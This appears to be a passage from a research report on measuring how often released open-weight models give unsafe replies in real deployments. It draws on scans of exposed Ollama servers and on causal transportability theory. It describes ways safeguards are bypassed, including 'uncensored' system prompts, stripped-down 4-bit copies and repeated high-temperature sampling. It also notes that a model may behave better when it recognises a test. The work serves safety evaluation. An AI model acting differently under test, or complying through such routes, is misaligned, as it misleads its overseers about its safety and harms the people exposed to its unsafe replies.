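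Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the target of a safety claim can be every copy in the world. *Silent Brothers*, a security study by SentinelLABS, compares released weights to ordinary software files, since people can copy, convert and retrain the weights and build them into systems that the developer never sees. There is no central record of how people use them. Ollama's *FAQ* states that the company does not see the prompts of people who run models on their own machines. The developer also has to say whether a retrained copy still counts as its model. If it does, the target includes copies that someone has trained to stop refusing, and few claims about refusals would hold for those copies.

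### A scan of exposed machines

The best evidence on how people configure released weights comes from machines their owners left open to the internet. Over 293 days, SentinelLABS and Censys, a company that maps the internet, searched for such machines running Ollama. They recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 reachable machines in 130 countries.

Compressed formats with 4 bits per number made up 72% of all observed quantizations, compared with 19% for 16 bits. One 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, appeared on 48% of hosts and was the most common format on university networks, large cloud services, small hosting companies, and home or telecom networks. A developer that tests only the 16-bit original is therefore testing a copy that most of these machines do not hold, so it matters in practice how much 4-bit formats weaken refusals.

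At least 201 hosts, or about one in 870, used standardised "uncensored" system prompts, which tell the model to ignore its safety training. SentinelLABS treats this count as a minimum because the scan could read only the prompts that hosts returned when queried. About 48% of hosts advertised tool calling, which lets a model run code or contact other systems, so a test without tools leaves out a capability that these hosts offer.

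These findings describe part of one side of the joint distribution. A scan lists the models on a machine but doesn't record what users ask them. Public collections of chatbot conversations, such as WildChat, can supply some of that information.

### Who is missing from the scan

Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on unless someone changes the setup. A scan will therefore never find a student who installs it on a laptop and keeps the default settings. It will find only machines whose owners opened them to outside connections, on purpose or by accident. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can easily happen by accident, because the standard instructions for running Ollama in Docker, a tool for packaging software, open it to outside connections by default.

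Xu and colleagues scanned for open Ollama machines every day for a year, and their results suggest that many were rented servers. More than half of the addresses had no registered name that indicated the type of network. Of the rest, 57% belonged to cloud or hosting companies and 22% were home or telecom connections. SentinelLABS put 56% of hosts on fixed telecom networks under one classification and 32% on telecom or home networks under another, so even the share of home machines within the scan is uncertain.

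Some of the machines are not real deployments. For *Ollama Drama* (2025), Censys searched on a single day and found 21,100 hosts. It removed about half as probable honeypots, which are decoys that security researchers set up to attract attackers, and sent two harmless questions to the remaining 10,600. Only about 1,500 answered at least one.

The owner of an open Ollama server did not necessarily choose the models on it, because anyone who can reach the server can add models. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company Rapid7 found signs of outsiders on 4,209 of 7,675 open servers (54.8%) in November 2026.

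This may have distorted the precision figures. The most common model in Xu and colleagues' data was smollm2:135m, a tiny model with 135 million parameters. It is almost certainly a 16-bit copy, because the download is 271 MB and the parameters would take up 270 MB at two bytes each. Xu and colleagues suggest that people set up servers with common models and then leave them, but strangers would produce the same pattern if they loaded the smallest model they could find to check whether a server works. If SentinelLABS's data contain many such copies, the 4-bit share among models people actually talk to is higher than 72%.

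Home computers tend to have less memory than rented servers, which also suggests that the users the scan missed compress their models more. Q4_K_M was the most common format on every type of network, so 4-bit copies are probably common among local users in general. The exact percentages may not apply to them, and the count of uncensored prompts is an even weaker guide to private machines, which outsiders cannot inspect.

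### What the software does by default

Many people never choose a configuration, so the defaults of popular programs are a second source of evidence. The table gives the documented defaults for Ollama and for llama-server, the server program included with llama.cpp. The llama-server values come from Debian's manual page. A model's packager can override Ollama's sampling defaults, as in the Gemma 4 download.

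| Setting | Ollama | llama-server |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Top-p | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Context length | About 4,000 to 256,000 tokens, depending on graphics memory | The model's own setting |
| Precision | Depends on the download | Q4_K_M, if available |

Even the small difference in top-p can change whether a model always refuses. In the Background's example, Ollama's default top-p made the model refuse every time. By default, llama-server uses a higher top-p and applies it before temperature, so the helpful token remains a candidate, and the model picks it about 3% of the time at temperature 0.8.

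Context length is the amount of text, in tokens, that a model can consider at once. Ollama's *Context length* page gives a default of about 4,000 tokens for machines with less than 24 GB of graphics memory and 256,000 for those with at least 48 GB. A safety test that hides a harmful instruction in a 20,000-token document could not run in full on the smaller machine unless someone changed the settings.

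Ollama's FAQ gives a flat default of 4,096 tokens, but its reference for model files still gives 2,048. The lower figure is probably out of date, because version 0.6.7 raised the default from 2,048 to 4,096, according to tidely, in *ollama*, a note on a change to the code editor Zed. But old installations keep the old default. Xu and colleagues found that the most common version over their year of scanning was 0.1.33, released in 2024. Of the machines they followed that ran versions with known security flaws, at most 2.9% upgraded while keeping the same address.

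Precision can also depend on the user's hardware. LM Studio, another popular program, advises users on its help page *Download an LLM* to choose "a 4-bit option or higher" if their machine can run it. Hugging Face's *GGUF usage with LM Studio* explains that the program highlights a recommended copy for the user's hardware. Two people who accept the recommendation for the same model may therefore get different weights.

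### What to count

Defining the target deployment requires deciding how much weight to give each machine and setting, even when the list of them is complete. In SentinelLABS's data, the 13% of hosts that appeared in more than 100 observations accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. The 36% of hosts that appeared exactly once accounted for less than 1%.

Suppose the model fails on 2% of test requests on the frequently seen hosts and on 6% elsewhere. The average failure rate is 5.5% if every host counts equally and just under 3.0% if every observation counts equally, so a developer could truthfully announce either number.

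The weighting does not always make a difference. SentinelLABS ranked model families by hosts, by observations and by days on which each host appeared, and Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 took the first three places every time. But weighting tends to change rates more readily than rankings, and an observation is a poor measure of use because it shows only that a machine was switched on and reachable. A scanner would count two servers once each, even though one may handle thousands of a company's conversations a day and the other, forgotten, may handle none.

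The number of addresses that contact a server can far exceed the number that use its model. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoy servers that received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses in four weeks. Roughly three-quarters of the requests only checked what was on the server, and only about 6% of the addresses sent a request for a model to generate anything. Counting every address as a user of the model would therefore have overstated the number of users by a factor of about 17. The requests came from people probing open machines, so they are weak evidence of how ordinary users behave.

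The right unit depends on the decision. A packager that wants to know how many customers have received an unreliable copy should count machines. A tester estimating the chance that the next conversation goes wrong should count conversations. A government deciding whether a model's release is acceptable presumably cares about harm, so it should multiply the probability of each unsafe reply by the expected damage from that reply. Those damage estimates will be rough, but leaving them out treats a rude joke and working instructions for a weapon as equally bad.

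### When a rare configuration does most of the harm

The choice matters most when a small group of users does nearly all the damage. Suppose 200 of 175,000 hosts use an uncensored system prompt, which is close to the proportion SentinelLABS found. The other figures in this example are invented. Ordinary hosts each have 100 conversations a month, one in 1,000 with a dangerous request, and the model complies with 5% of those requests. Uncensored hosts each have 500 conversations a month, one in ten with a dangerous request, and the model complies with 90%. Their users are also more likely to act on the answers, so each unsafe reply does ten times as much harm as one from an ordinary host.

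| Monthly total | Ordinary hosts | Uncensored hosts | Uncensored share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts | 174,800 | 200 | 0.11% |
| Conversations | 17,480,000 | 100,000 | 0.57% |
| Unsafe replies | 874 | 9,000 | 91% |
| Harm (one ordinary unsafe reply = 1) | 874 | 90,000 | 99% |

A tester who picked 1,000 hosts at random would have about a 32% chance of finding no uncensored host. In that case, the measured failure rate would be about 0.005% of conversations, when the true rate is 0.056%, eleven times as high. The tester can avoid this error by deliberately testing the uncensored prompt and giving it its proper weight in the total. Further training that eliminated every failure on the ordinary hosts would prevent 1% of the harm.

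The result depends on guesses about the rare group. If only one in 100 of the group's conversations contained a dangerous request, it would produce 900 unsafe replies, about half of the total. Those replies would still account for 91% of the harm if the tenfold multiplier were right, but only about half if they were no more harmful than the rest. Research on what this group asks for would therefore improve the estimate far more than another thousand tests at the default settings.

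A developer can reasonably exclude these users from its safety claim because they switched off the safeguards on purpose, as long as the claim says so. "The model rarely complies under its default system prompt" is useful to a company that will keep that prompt. It is not evidence that releasing the weights is safe, because release lets people run the model with a different prompt.

A better objection is that the release has added little harm if the 200 operators would otherwise have used another model that complies just as readily, even though 99% of the harm involving this model passes through their machines. To judge a release, a government needs to compare how much harm occurs when the model is available with how much would occur if it were not, and a single model's failure rate cannot provide that comparison.

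Sometimes a deployment's settings are ordinary but the kind of person sending the prompts is rare. Sysdig, a security company, describes an attacker who found an exposed Ollama server and used it to run an attack tool. A survey of configurations would record the owner's settings for that server but not who was sending the requests.

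## Transportability: when a test result carries over

If a model was tested only under other conditions, evaluators with a description of the target deployment still have to calculate the failure rate there from those tests, and they need to know when the calculation is sound. The lists of threats to validity that Campbell began are of limited use for this because they cover what can go wrong when people apply a result elsewhere. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, looked for conditions under which the result would be correct.

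Pearl and Bareinboim observe that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", because stating an assumption invites criticism. In their theory of transportability, researchers state their assumptions in a diagram. They can then use the theory to determine whether an answer for the target setting follows from the diagram, the experiment and any data available from that setting.

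### Causal graphs and interventions

Pearl and Bareinboim's main example is a trial in Los Angeles whose result someone wants to apply to New York. They begin with a causal graph, which has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. X is the treatment, Y is the outcome and Z is the patient's age. Arrows run from X to Y and from Z to Y, because both treatment and age may affect recovery. Another runs from Z to X, because older people are more likely to seek treatment. Each variable's value depends on the variables with arrows into it and on background factors that the graph leaves out. If no arrow connects two variables, the researcher is assuming that neither directly affects the other.

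The do-operator distinguishes intervening on a variable from observing it. P(y | x) is the probability of outcome y among people who happened to take treatment x, while P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y if a researcher gave x to everyone. In the graph, do(x) removes every arrow into X and fixes X at x, so age no longer influences who gets treated. A randomized trial has the same effect, because chance decides who gets the treatment.

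For chatbots, P(y | x) and P(y | do(x)) can differ greatly. Suppose models A and B are equally popular and each complies with 10% of harmful prompts, but 1% of the prompts that A receives are harmful, compared with 5% for B. The rate of harmful compliance in the logs, P(y | x), is then 0.1% for A and 0.5% for B. If either model served everyone, 3% of its prompts would be harmful, so P(y | do(x)) is 0.3% for both. B looks five times as dangerous in the logs only because its users send a larger share of harmful prompts.

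### Selection diagrams

The theory covers an experimental setting and a target setting that share a graph. An asterisk marks probabilities in the target, so P*(z) is the age distribution in New York. To turn the graph into a selection diagram, the researcher adds a node, S, with an arrow to the variable, for each variable that may be determined differently in the two settings. The variable may respond differently to its causes, or its background factors may be distributed differently. New Yorkers in the example are older on average, so the diagram has an arrow from S to Z.

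The researcher makes the strongest claims by leaving arrows out. By omitting the arrow from S to Y, the researcher assumes that patients of the same age who get the same treatment have the same chance of recovery in both cities. A researcher unwilling to assume anything has to point a selection node at every variable, and then the Los Angeles trial gives no information about New York.

An arrow from S to X does not affect whether a result carries over. New Yorkers may be more likely than Angelenos to choose the treatment, but do(x) removes every arrow into X, including the one from S.

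### The transport formula

The simplest transport formula takes three steps to derive.

1. By the ordinary rules of probability, the result for New York is an average over age groups: P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P*(y | do(x), z) P*(z | do(x)), where Σ means adding up over all values of z.
2. The treatment does not change anyone's age, so P*(z | do(x)) is just P*(z).
3. The result for each age group is the same in both cities, so P*(y | do(x), z) equals P(y | do(x), z), which the Los Angeles trial measured.

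Together these give

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P*(z).

Suppose that 80% of younger patients and 50% of older patients recover with the treatment, and that younger people make up 70% of the population in Los Angeles but 40% in New York. The Los Angeles trial finds that 71% recover. For New York, the formula predicts 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 50%, or 62%.

Demographers have reweighted results like this for about a century, under the name of standardization. Pearl and Bareinboim add a condition for when it is valid, which they call S-admissibility. The condition holds if, once the arrows into X are deleted, holding X and Z fixed blocks every path between S and Y, whichever way the arrows point. This justifies the formula's third step. Holding a variable fixed normally blocks a path that runs through it, unless two arrows on the path meet head to head at that variable, because fixing a common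 effect makes its causes informative about each other. In the age example, the only path is S → Z → Y, and holding age fixed blocks it.

### Where reweighting goes wrong

Suppose the trial recorded patients' language skills but not their ages. Language skill has no effect on recovery, but older people tend to be more skilled. The researchers find that New Yorkers are more skilled than Angelenos. If this is because New Yorkers are older, the trial result needs adjusting. If the two cities have the same age distribution and New Yorkers learn earlier, the trial result applies as it stands, and adjusting it for skill would introduce an error.

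This example uses the recovery rates above and assumes that 70% of people in both cities are in the younger group. In Los Angeles, 20% of younger and 80% of older people have high skill, while in New York 60% and 80% do. The true recovery rate is 71% in both cities, but reweighting the Los Angeles results by skill gives 66.5% for New York, an error of 4.5 percentage points. Researchers can't detect this error from data on treatment, skill and recovery, however much they have, because the same data could occur if skill did cause recovery. To detect it, they have to know why the cities differ.

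A safety tester could make this mistake by reweighting results by type of machine. Laptops often run 4-bit copies of a model, but the laptop itself does not make the model comply. If next year's laptops have more memory and their owners switch to 16-bit copies, last year's failure rate for laptops no longer applies.

Reweighting also needs care when the treatment changes Z. Suppose Z is cholesterol level, and a drug helps prevent heart disease by changing it. The weights must then be P*(z | do(x)), the distribution of cholesterol levels that people in the target would have after taking the drug rather than before. The same problem can arise with a model that refuses often, if users respond by removing its system prompt. A developer that took its weights from the previous model's logs would then underestimate the share of use without a system prompt. In *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection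 for standardizing causal effects* (2019), Huitfeldt, Swanson and colleagues knew of no published case with a convincing argument that an effect could be transported only by adjusting for something the treatment had changed.

For some diagrams, no formula can calculate the effect in the new setting from the available data. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues, 2026) describes a therapy that city hospitals have tested and a rural region wants to adopt. Suppose patients may recover differently in the countryside, so S points at Y, and an unmeasured factor such as income affects both who gets the therapy and who recovers. The city trial then does not apply, and rural records cannot replace it, because treated and untreated rural patients differ in income. Two causal models can fit all the data and still give different effects for the therapy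 in the rural region. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) gives a procedure that finds a formula whenever one exists and identifies the diagrams that have none.

### From patients to prompts

For a safety test, let x be the released model, y an unsafe reply, and z the combination of prompt class and configuration. (The previous section used x for a prompt.) Then P(y | do(x), z) is the failure rate that a tester measures for one such combination, and P*(z) is that combination's share of real use. The sum has the same form as the failure rate in the target deployment, but with measured rates in place of the true ones. S-admissibility is the condition for this substitution.

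Few AI researchers have used the theory so far, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that interpretability researchers have largely not adopted its tools. The paper applies the theory to steering vectors, which are changes to a model's internal activity that alter its behaviour. If a steering vector makes a model honest on one set of prompts, researchers need to know whether it will do so on other prompts, in other models or after release.

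Safety testers can fill gaps in their data much more easily than medical researchers can. If a medical trial enrolled nobody over 75, no statistical method can recover the missing result for that age group, as Frattini, Torkar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Improving the External Validity of Software Engineering Experiments with Transportability Methods*. If nobody has tested the 4-bit copy of a model without a system prompt, a tester can download it and run the same 520 requests that afternoon. The tester can also send identical prompts to every configuration, whereas a patient cannot both take a drug and not take it. Some configurations, such as those that rely on an operator's private system prompt or filter, remain out of reach, but most can be tested.

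Testers can get results for most configurations but often do not know how much weight to give each one, because there is no full count of the configurations in use. Scans of exposed machines give only a partial picture. Medical researchers often know the makeup of their target population, such as New York's age distribution from the census, but lack results for some of the people in it.

### A worked example

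Suppose a model receives 80% of its prompts at its default settings and 20% at stripped-down settings, such as a 4-bit copy with no system prompt. People who use the stripped-down settings send harmful prompts more often, and the model complies with those prompts more often. Suppose also that harmless prompts never lead to unsafe replies.

| | Default | Stripped-down |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all prompts | 80% | 20% |
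| Harmful share of those prompts | 1% | 10% |
| Harmful prompts that get an unsafe reply | 2% | 20% |
| Contribution to the overall rate, per 100,000 prompts | 16 | 400 |

The variable z has four values, since a prompt can be harmful or harmless in either configuration. The two harmless classes contribute nothing to the sum. Harmful prompts at default settings make up 0.8% of all use, and those at stripped-down settings make up 2%. The formula therefore gives 0.008 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.20, or 416 unsafe replies per 100,000 prompts.

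A developer that studied only default use would report 20 per 100,000, about a twentieth of the true rate. If it then learned that 2.8% of all prompts are harmful and corrected for that alone, it would get 56 per 100,000, which is still too low because z would include the prompt class but not the configuration.

A developer who tests both configurations will still get the wrong result by averaging prompts and settings separately, the mistake described in the previous section. The average compliance rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20%, or 5.6%, and multiplying it by 2.8% gives 157 per 100,000. This omits the covariance between the two quantities. With two groups, the covariance is the product of the groups' shares and the gap between the groups in each quantity. Here that is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.09 × 0.18, or 259 per 100,000. Adding that to 157 gives 416.

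A developer can also publish its results in a way that prevents others from doing the calculation. Suppose it sends 500 harmful prompts to each configuration and reports only that the model complied with 11% of the total. Even a reader who knows the mix of use cannot recover the 2% and 20%, because the average could also come from 22% and 0%, which would give a rate of 176, or from 0% and 22%, which would give 440. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, therefore argues that a report should keep the detail later users will need, such as scores for individual prompts. If the raw data are too sensitive to release, the developer can give auditors controlled access.

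The same formula can combine results from organisations that test different configurations. If the developer publishes the 2% and an outside group publishes the 20%, each figure belongs in its own row. In *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, Pearl (2012) criticises the usual practice of taking a weighted average of all the studies on a question as "averaging apples and oranges to infer properties of bananas". The figures must still measure the same thing. If the outside group's judge counts a partial answer as unsafe and the developer's does not, part of the gap between 2% and 20% comes from that difference in scoring.

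Once both rates are known, the overall rate depends only on s, the percentage of prompts that arrive at stripped-down settings. The rate per 100,000 is 20 + 19.8 × s, which is about 40 if s is 1%, 119 if s is 5%, and 416 at the 20% in the example. A developer that does not know s can publish the equation and let each host insert its own figure, provided the harmful shares are similar from host to host.

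### What the calculation assumes

The figure of 416 depends on testing every configuration in use. If nobody tests the stripped-down settings, the model might comply with none of the harmful prompts there or with all of them, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 16 to 2,016 per 100,000. If the tester also doesn't know that 10% of stripped-down prompts are harmful, the upper limit rises to 20,016.

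A few tests are enough to satisfy the assumption formally, but they leave the answer imprecise. If the tester tries 10 harmful prompts at stripped-down settings and the model complies with two, the 95% confidence interval for the compliance rate runs from about 3% to 56%, and the overall rate could be from 66 to 1,128. With 100 unsafe replies to 500 prompts, the range for the overall rate is about 350 to 490. Frattini and colleagues found a similar problem in 50 runs of a simulation where inexperienced programmers were much more likely to join a trial. The plain trial average greatly overestimated the effect of an AI tool. Two transport methods came close to the true value, but the one that gave extra weight to the few experienced participants was much less stable. The simulation was a favourable test of both methods because its designers made the assumptions true.

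Prompts need the same coverage as configurations. Kaur shows that a test with no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment unless something links the test prompts to the deployment prompts, because all the failures could come from prompts that are very rare in the test and very common in use. Kaur also compared two safety benchmarks with 9,089 real chatbot queries. By a standard measure, benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. But the queries came from ordinary users, so the benchmarks may still be close to what attackers send.

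Another assumption is that z includes every effect modifier that differs between test and deployment. Suppose all the harmful prompts in the test are blunt, but half of those that people send in stripped-down settings are disguised, for example as fiction. If the model complies with 20% of the blunt prompts and 60% of the disguised ones, its compliance rate in those settings is 40%, and the overall rate is 816. The prediction is only about half the true figure, even though the test included both configurations and both prompt classes.

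There are good reasons to expect unlisted modifiers in language models. Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, note that a model can make quite different decisions in situations that offer identical payoffs and differ only in presentation. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a guide for psychologists who study language models, advises that causal claims must often be limited to the exact wording tested. A stable average score offers only weak reassurance. Reynolds cites a dataset in which researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. The average score typically moved by only 0.7 percentage points, while scores on individual questions moved by nearly 7 points, some up and some down. If a deployment contains a larger share of the questions that got worse, its average will fall.

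Reynolds also shows how an unlisted modifier can invalidate a conclusion drawn from two sound studies. Suppose that legal research tools with higher benchmark scores make fewer errors in their drafts, and that lawyers catch 90% of the errors when they review drafts from all the tools. Lawyers may still catch fewer than 90% of the best tools' errors if those tools fail mainly by leaving out a relevant case, which a reviewer can easily miss, while the worst tools invent citations, which any reviewer catches. A developer could similarly overestimate an external filter that catches most unsafe replies at default settings but few at stripped-down ones.

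Dividing z more finely is the obvious remedy, but the number of classes grows quickly. With ten classes of prompt, the 2,550 combinations of Gemma 4 variant, temperature and system prompt in the Background would become 25,500. At 299 prompts for each, the tester would have to score about 7.6 million replies, and would still need to know how much use falls into each class. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that their conditions are so demanding because they allow every variable to modify the effect of every other. A tester who assumes that temperature and system prompt act independently can test far fewer combinations, but the result may be wrong if they interact.

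The calculation also assumes that no selection node points directly at the outcome, meaning that with the same model, prompt class and configuration, an unsafe reply is as likely in deployment as in the test. This assumption can fail for software as well as for patients, even though the same weights, text and sampling settings should give the same probabilities. A host may change its software without telling anyone, or the model may recognise tests and behave better in them. A change of judge can also violate the assumption. If the developer's live monitor detects only half of the unsafe replies that the test's judge would have counted, it will record 208 per 100,000 where the formula predicted 416, and the developer may conclude that the model is safer than expected.

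When an arrow runs directly from S to Y, adding variables to z doesn't help, because there is no variable between S and Y to hold fixed. The developer then needs results from the deployment itself. Those results are sufficient if no hidden variable affects both which model people use and how often they get unsafe replies. The earlier example of models A and B didn't meet this condition, because B's users sent more harmful prompts.

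### Which effect stays the same?

Huitfeldt and colleagues think that the transport formula is often too strict. It requires the outcome within each class to be the same in both settings, so z has to account for every cause of the outcome that differs between them. Their example is a trial that found homeopathy has no effect on heart disease. If the target population differs from the trial's participants in some unmeasured cause of heart disease, a researcher who relied on a selection diagram would probably have to say that homeopathy's effect in the target population is unknown, although there may be good reason to expect no effect there either.

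A researcher can make the weaker assumption that only the treatment's effect stays the same, not the outcome itself. Then z needs to include only the variables that change the size of the effect. But the size of the effect depends on how it is measured. *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) uses data on drugs for high blood pressure. The drugs cut the five-year risk of stroke from 1.5% to 0.9% for patients at low risk, and from 20% to 12% for patients at higher risk. The risk ratio is 0.6 in both groups, but the absolute reduction is 0.6 percentage points in one and 8 points in the other. A researcher could therefore carry the ratio from one group to the other, but using the difference would give a badly wrong estimate.

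The choice of measure matters just as much when a developer compares a new model with an old one. Suppose safety training cuts compliance with harmful prompts at default settings from 4% in the old model to 2% in the new one. Nobody has tested the new model at stripped-down settings, but the old one complied with 40% of them there, according to logs. The prediction for the new model at those settings depends on which measure of the improvement stays constant.

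| Measure that stays constant | Value at default settings | Predicted compliance when stripped down | Overall rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of failure rates | 0.5 | 20% | 416 |
| Odds ratio | 0.49 | 24.6% | 508 |
| Difference in failure rates | −2 points | 38% | 776 |
| Ratio of success (safe reply) rates | 1.02 | 38.75% | 791 |

All four rows fit the default results perfectly, so the developer needs a view of how the training works to choose between them. For a treatment that lowers risk, the approach Huitfeldt and colleagues describe usually favours the ratio of failure rates (the risk ratio). That ratio stays constant across settings if the treatment prevents the same fraction of would-be cases in each and never causes one. Colnet and colleagues find that the risk difference is easier to generalize overall, but they too describe a model for yes-or-no outcomes in which the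 risk ratio is the natural measure of a beneficial treatment.

Testers can check directly whether the training causes failures. At temperature 0, a developer can send the same prompts to the old and new models and count those that the old model refuses and the new one answers. If there are many, the training does cause some failures, and the argument for the ratio is weak. A doctor cannot run this check, because nobody can see how a treated patient would have done without the drug. Even if the developer finds no such prompts at default settings, the ratio may not carry over to other settings. If the training mainly taught the model to obey its safety prompt, it may prevent half the failures when that prompt is present and none when someone has deleted it.

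The ratio lets a developer combine old logs with new tests. Anything that raises both models' failure rates by the same factor, such as a trend toward disguised prompts, is already reflected in the logs and does not need to be included in z. But this method cannot estimate a failure rate for a developer's first model, or for a deployment that keeps no logs.

### When the answer is not identified

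The diagram and data may limit the answer even if they do not determine it. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) defines partial transportability as finding an upper bound that holds for every causal model consistent with the data and the selection diagram. The range of 16 to 2,016 is a very simple case that uses only the fact that a compliance rate lies between 0% and 100%. The paper's method searches over possible causal models for the worst case, and it can give tighter bounds when some processes are the same in both settings.

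They illustrate the danger of trusting good test results with three classifiers, programs that predict a label from other variables.

| Classifier | Error in test setting 1 | Error in test setting 2 | Error in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the label's causes and an unstable clue | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| Uses only the label's causes | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Uses a consequence of the label | 3% | 5% | 4% |

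The classifier with the lowest error in both tests does little better than chance in the target, because it uses a feature that is reliable in the tests but random in the target. The classifier that uses a consequence of the label does well everywhere, because the process that produces the consequence hardly depends on the setting. Someone who saw only the test results would choose the wrong classifier. A selection diagram would show an arrow from S to the unstable feature, which is a reason to calculate a worst case before relying on that feature.

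Felekis and colleagues address a situation familiar to developers, in which the target setting does not exist yet and there is no data from it. The researcher states a limit on how far the processes in the target may differ from those in the study, and the method gives an interval for the answer. In experiments on synthetic data and one ecological dataset, the intervals contained the true value when the limit was large enough to cover the real change, but nobody knows the size of that change before a release.

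In the worked example, a developer that has not tested the stripped-down settings could assume that removing safeguards never makes the model safer. The compliance rate in those settings would then be at least 2%, which raises the lower limit from 16 to 56. The developer might also assume that the stripped-down compliance rate is at most five times the default rate, which lowers the upper limit from 2,016 to 216. The resulting range of 56 to 216 would be far more useful if it were correct, but the true rate is 416. Running 500 harmful prompts on the stripped-down copy would give a slightly narrower range, about 350 to 490, that contains the true rate and needs neither assumption.

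Bounds are more helpful when the compliance rates are known and the mix of use is not. If surveys suggest that between 10% and 30% of prompts arrive at stripped-down settings, the overall compliance rate is between 218 and 614 per 100,000. A developer whose limit is 100 per 100,000 then knows the model exceeds it without a better survey. If the limit is 400, the developer needs to find out whether the stripped-down share is above or below about 19%.

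## Sampling settings and repeated attempts

In the worked example, each configuration had one rate of compliance with harmful prompts: 2% at default settings and 20% at stripped-down ones. Changing the temperature or top-p changes the configuration, so it can change that rate. Asking the same question again doesn't change the rate, but it adds another chance of compliance. Someone who tries 50 combinations of settings and gets one unsafe reply has both varied the configuration and made repeated attempts, and researchers have often measured the two effects together.

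In 2023 Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported that changing the sampling settings alone could raise some open models' rate of unsafe replies from 0% to over 95%. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) repeats this figure. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines how Huang's team scored one of its experiments. For each prompt, the team drew eight replies under each of 49 settings, picked the most harmful-looking of the 392, and counted the attack as successful if that reply was unsafe. A model that complied 1% of the time, whatever the settings, would fail this test on 98% of prompts.

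### The arithmetic of asking again

Let p be the chance that one reply to a certain prompt is unsafe (this p has nothing to do with top-p), and let k be the number of replies someone draws. Each reply is safe with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, all k are safe with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one unsafe reply is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.02 and k = 50, this is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%.

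The chance p of an unsafe reply differs between the prompts in a test. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) shows that the result for the whole set is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over the prompts, which depends on how p is distributed and not only on its mean. Suppose model A has a 2% chance of complying with each of 100 harmful prompts, while model B always complies with two of them and never with the other 98. Either model gives two unsafe replies on average in one pass through the list, a failure rate of 2%. After 50 passes, each has given about 100 unsafe replies, but model A's come from about 64 different prompts, while model B's all come from the same two.

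A developer who wants to predict the total number of unsafe replies across all users can treat A and B as equivalent, because the transport formula uses only the average rate. The two models are very different for someone who wants a single set of working instructions and is willing to ask 50 times. A tester who samples each prompt once can't tell which model is which, but sampling each prompt again would probably show it, because B fails on the same two prompts both times.

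Real models fall between A and B. Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed data from repeated attacks on several well-known models, using 159 harmful prompts. For any one prompt, the chance that every attempt had failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged over all prompts, that chance fell much more slowly, because a few prompts had a very small chance of success per attempt. Llama 3 8B was the exception because it had no such group of prompts, and the attacks succeeded on every prompt within the attackers' budget.

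### How temperature moves each prompt

Raising the temperature brings the odds between two tokens closer to even. This makes compliance more likely on prompts that the model usually refuses and less likely on prompts that it usually answers, so the average compliance rate over a set of prompts can rise or fall.

For example, suppose that at temperature 1 the odds are 1,000 to 1 in favor of a model refusing each of 95 harmful prompts out of 100, and 4 to 1 in favor of it answering each of the other five. As in the Background, the first token determines whether the model refuses or answers, and top-p and top-k are off.

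| Temperature | Unsafe replies in one pass (expected) | Prompts with at least one unsafe reply in 50 passes (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 9.6 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 80 |

When the temperature rises from 0 to 1, the failure rate falls slightly, but the number of prompts a persistent user can get answered nearly doubles. At temperature 2, the failure rate is a little higher than at 0, but a user who tries each prompt 50 times can get 80 of them answered.

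Chouldechova and colleagues found much the same pattern when they reran Huang's experiment on two Llama 2 chat models. They used the original 100 prompts and 49 settings, added temperatures of 1.5 and 2, and drew 49 replies per prompt under every setting, so they could separate the effect of the settings from the effect of repeated attempts. The chance that a single reply was unsafe stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts with at least one unsafe reply in 49 rose steadily with temperature. At higher temperatures, the chance of an unsafe reply fell for many prompts but rose from practically zero to slightly above it for others, and over 49 draws even a small chance can make at least one unsafe reply likely. Most of the effect in Huang's well-known 2023 result therefore seems to come from combining varied replies with many attempts.

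They also tested sending the same prompt repeatedly as an attack. They sampled Llama 2 7B 50 times at temperature 2 on each of another team's 160 prompts, and it gave at least one unsafe reply to 83% of them. That is close to the 88% that the best of 17 jailbreaking methods reached in the other team's study, though the two studies used different judges. However, many of the prompts are hardly dangerous, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps.

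A low top-p can rule out the unsafe token, as in the Background. With 50 passes at temperature 2 and a top-p of 0.9, the test would again expose only five of the example's 100 prompts. The cutoff is less clear-cut in real models, because a reply can open in many ways and can turn from refusal to compliance after the first word. In the Llama 2 experiment, the share of prompts with at least one unsafe reply also rose as top-p and top-k allowed more tokens.

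### How often the verdict changes

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) is the most direct test of how far a single sampled reply can be trusted. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests from two public collections to four open models, with no system prompt and with top-p and top-k off. Each model answered each request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 replies. A judge model labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

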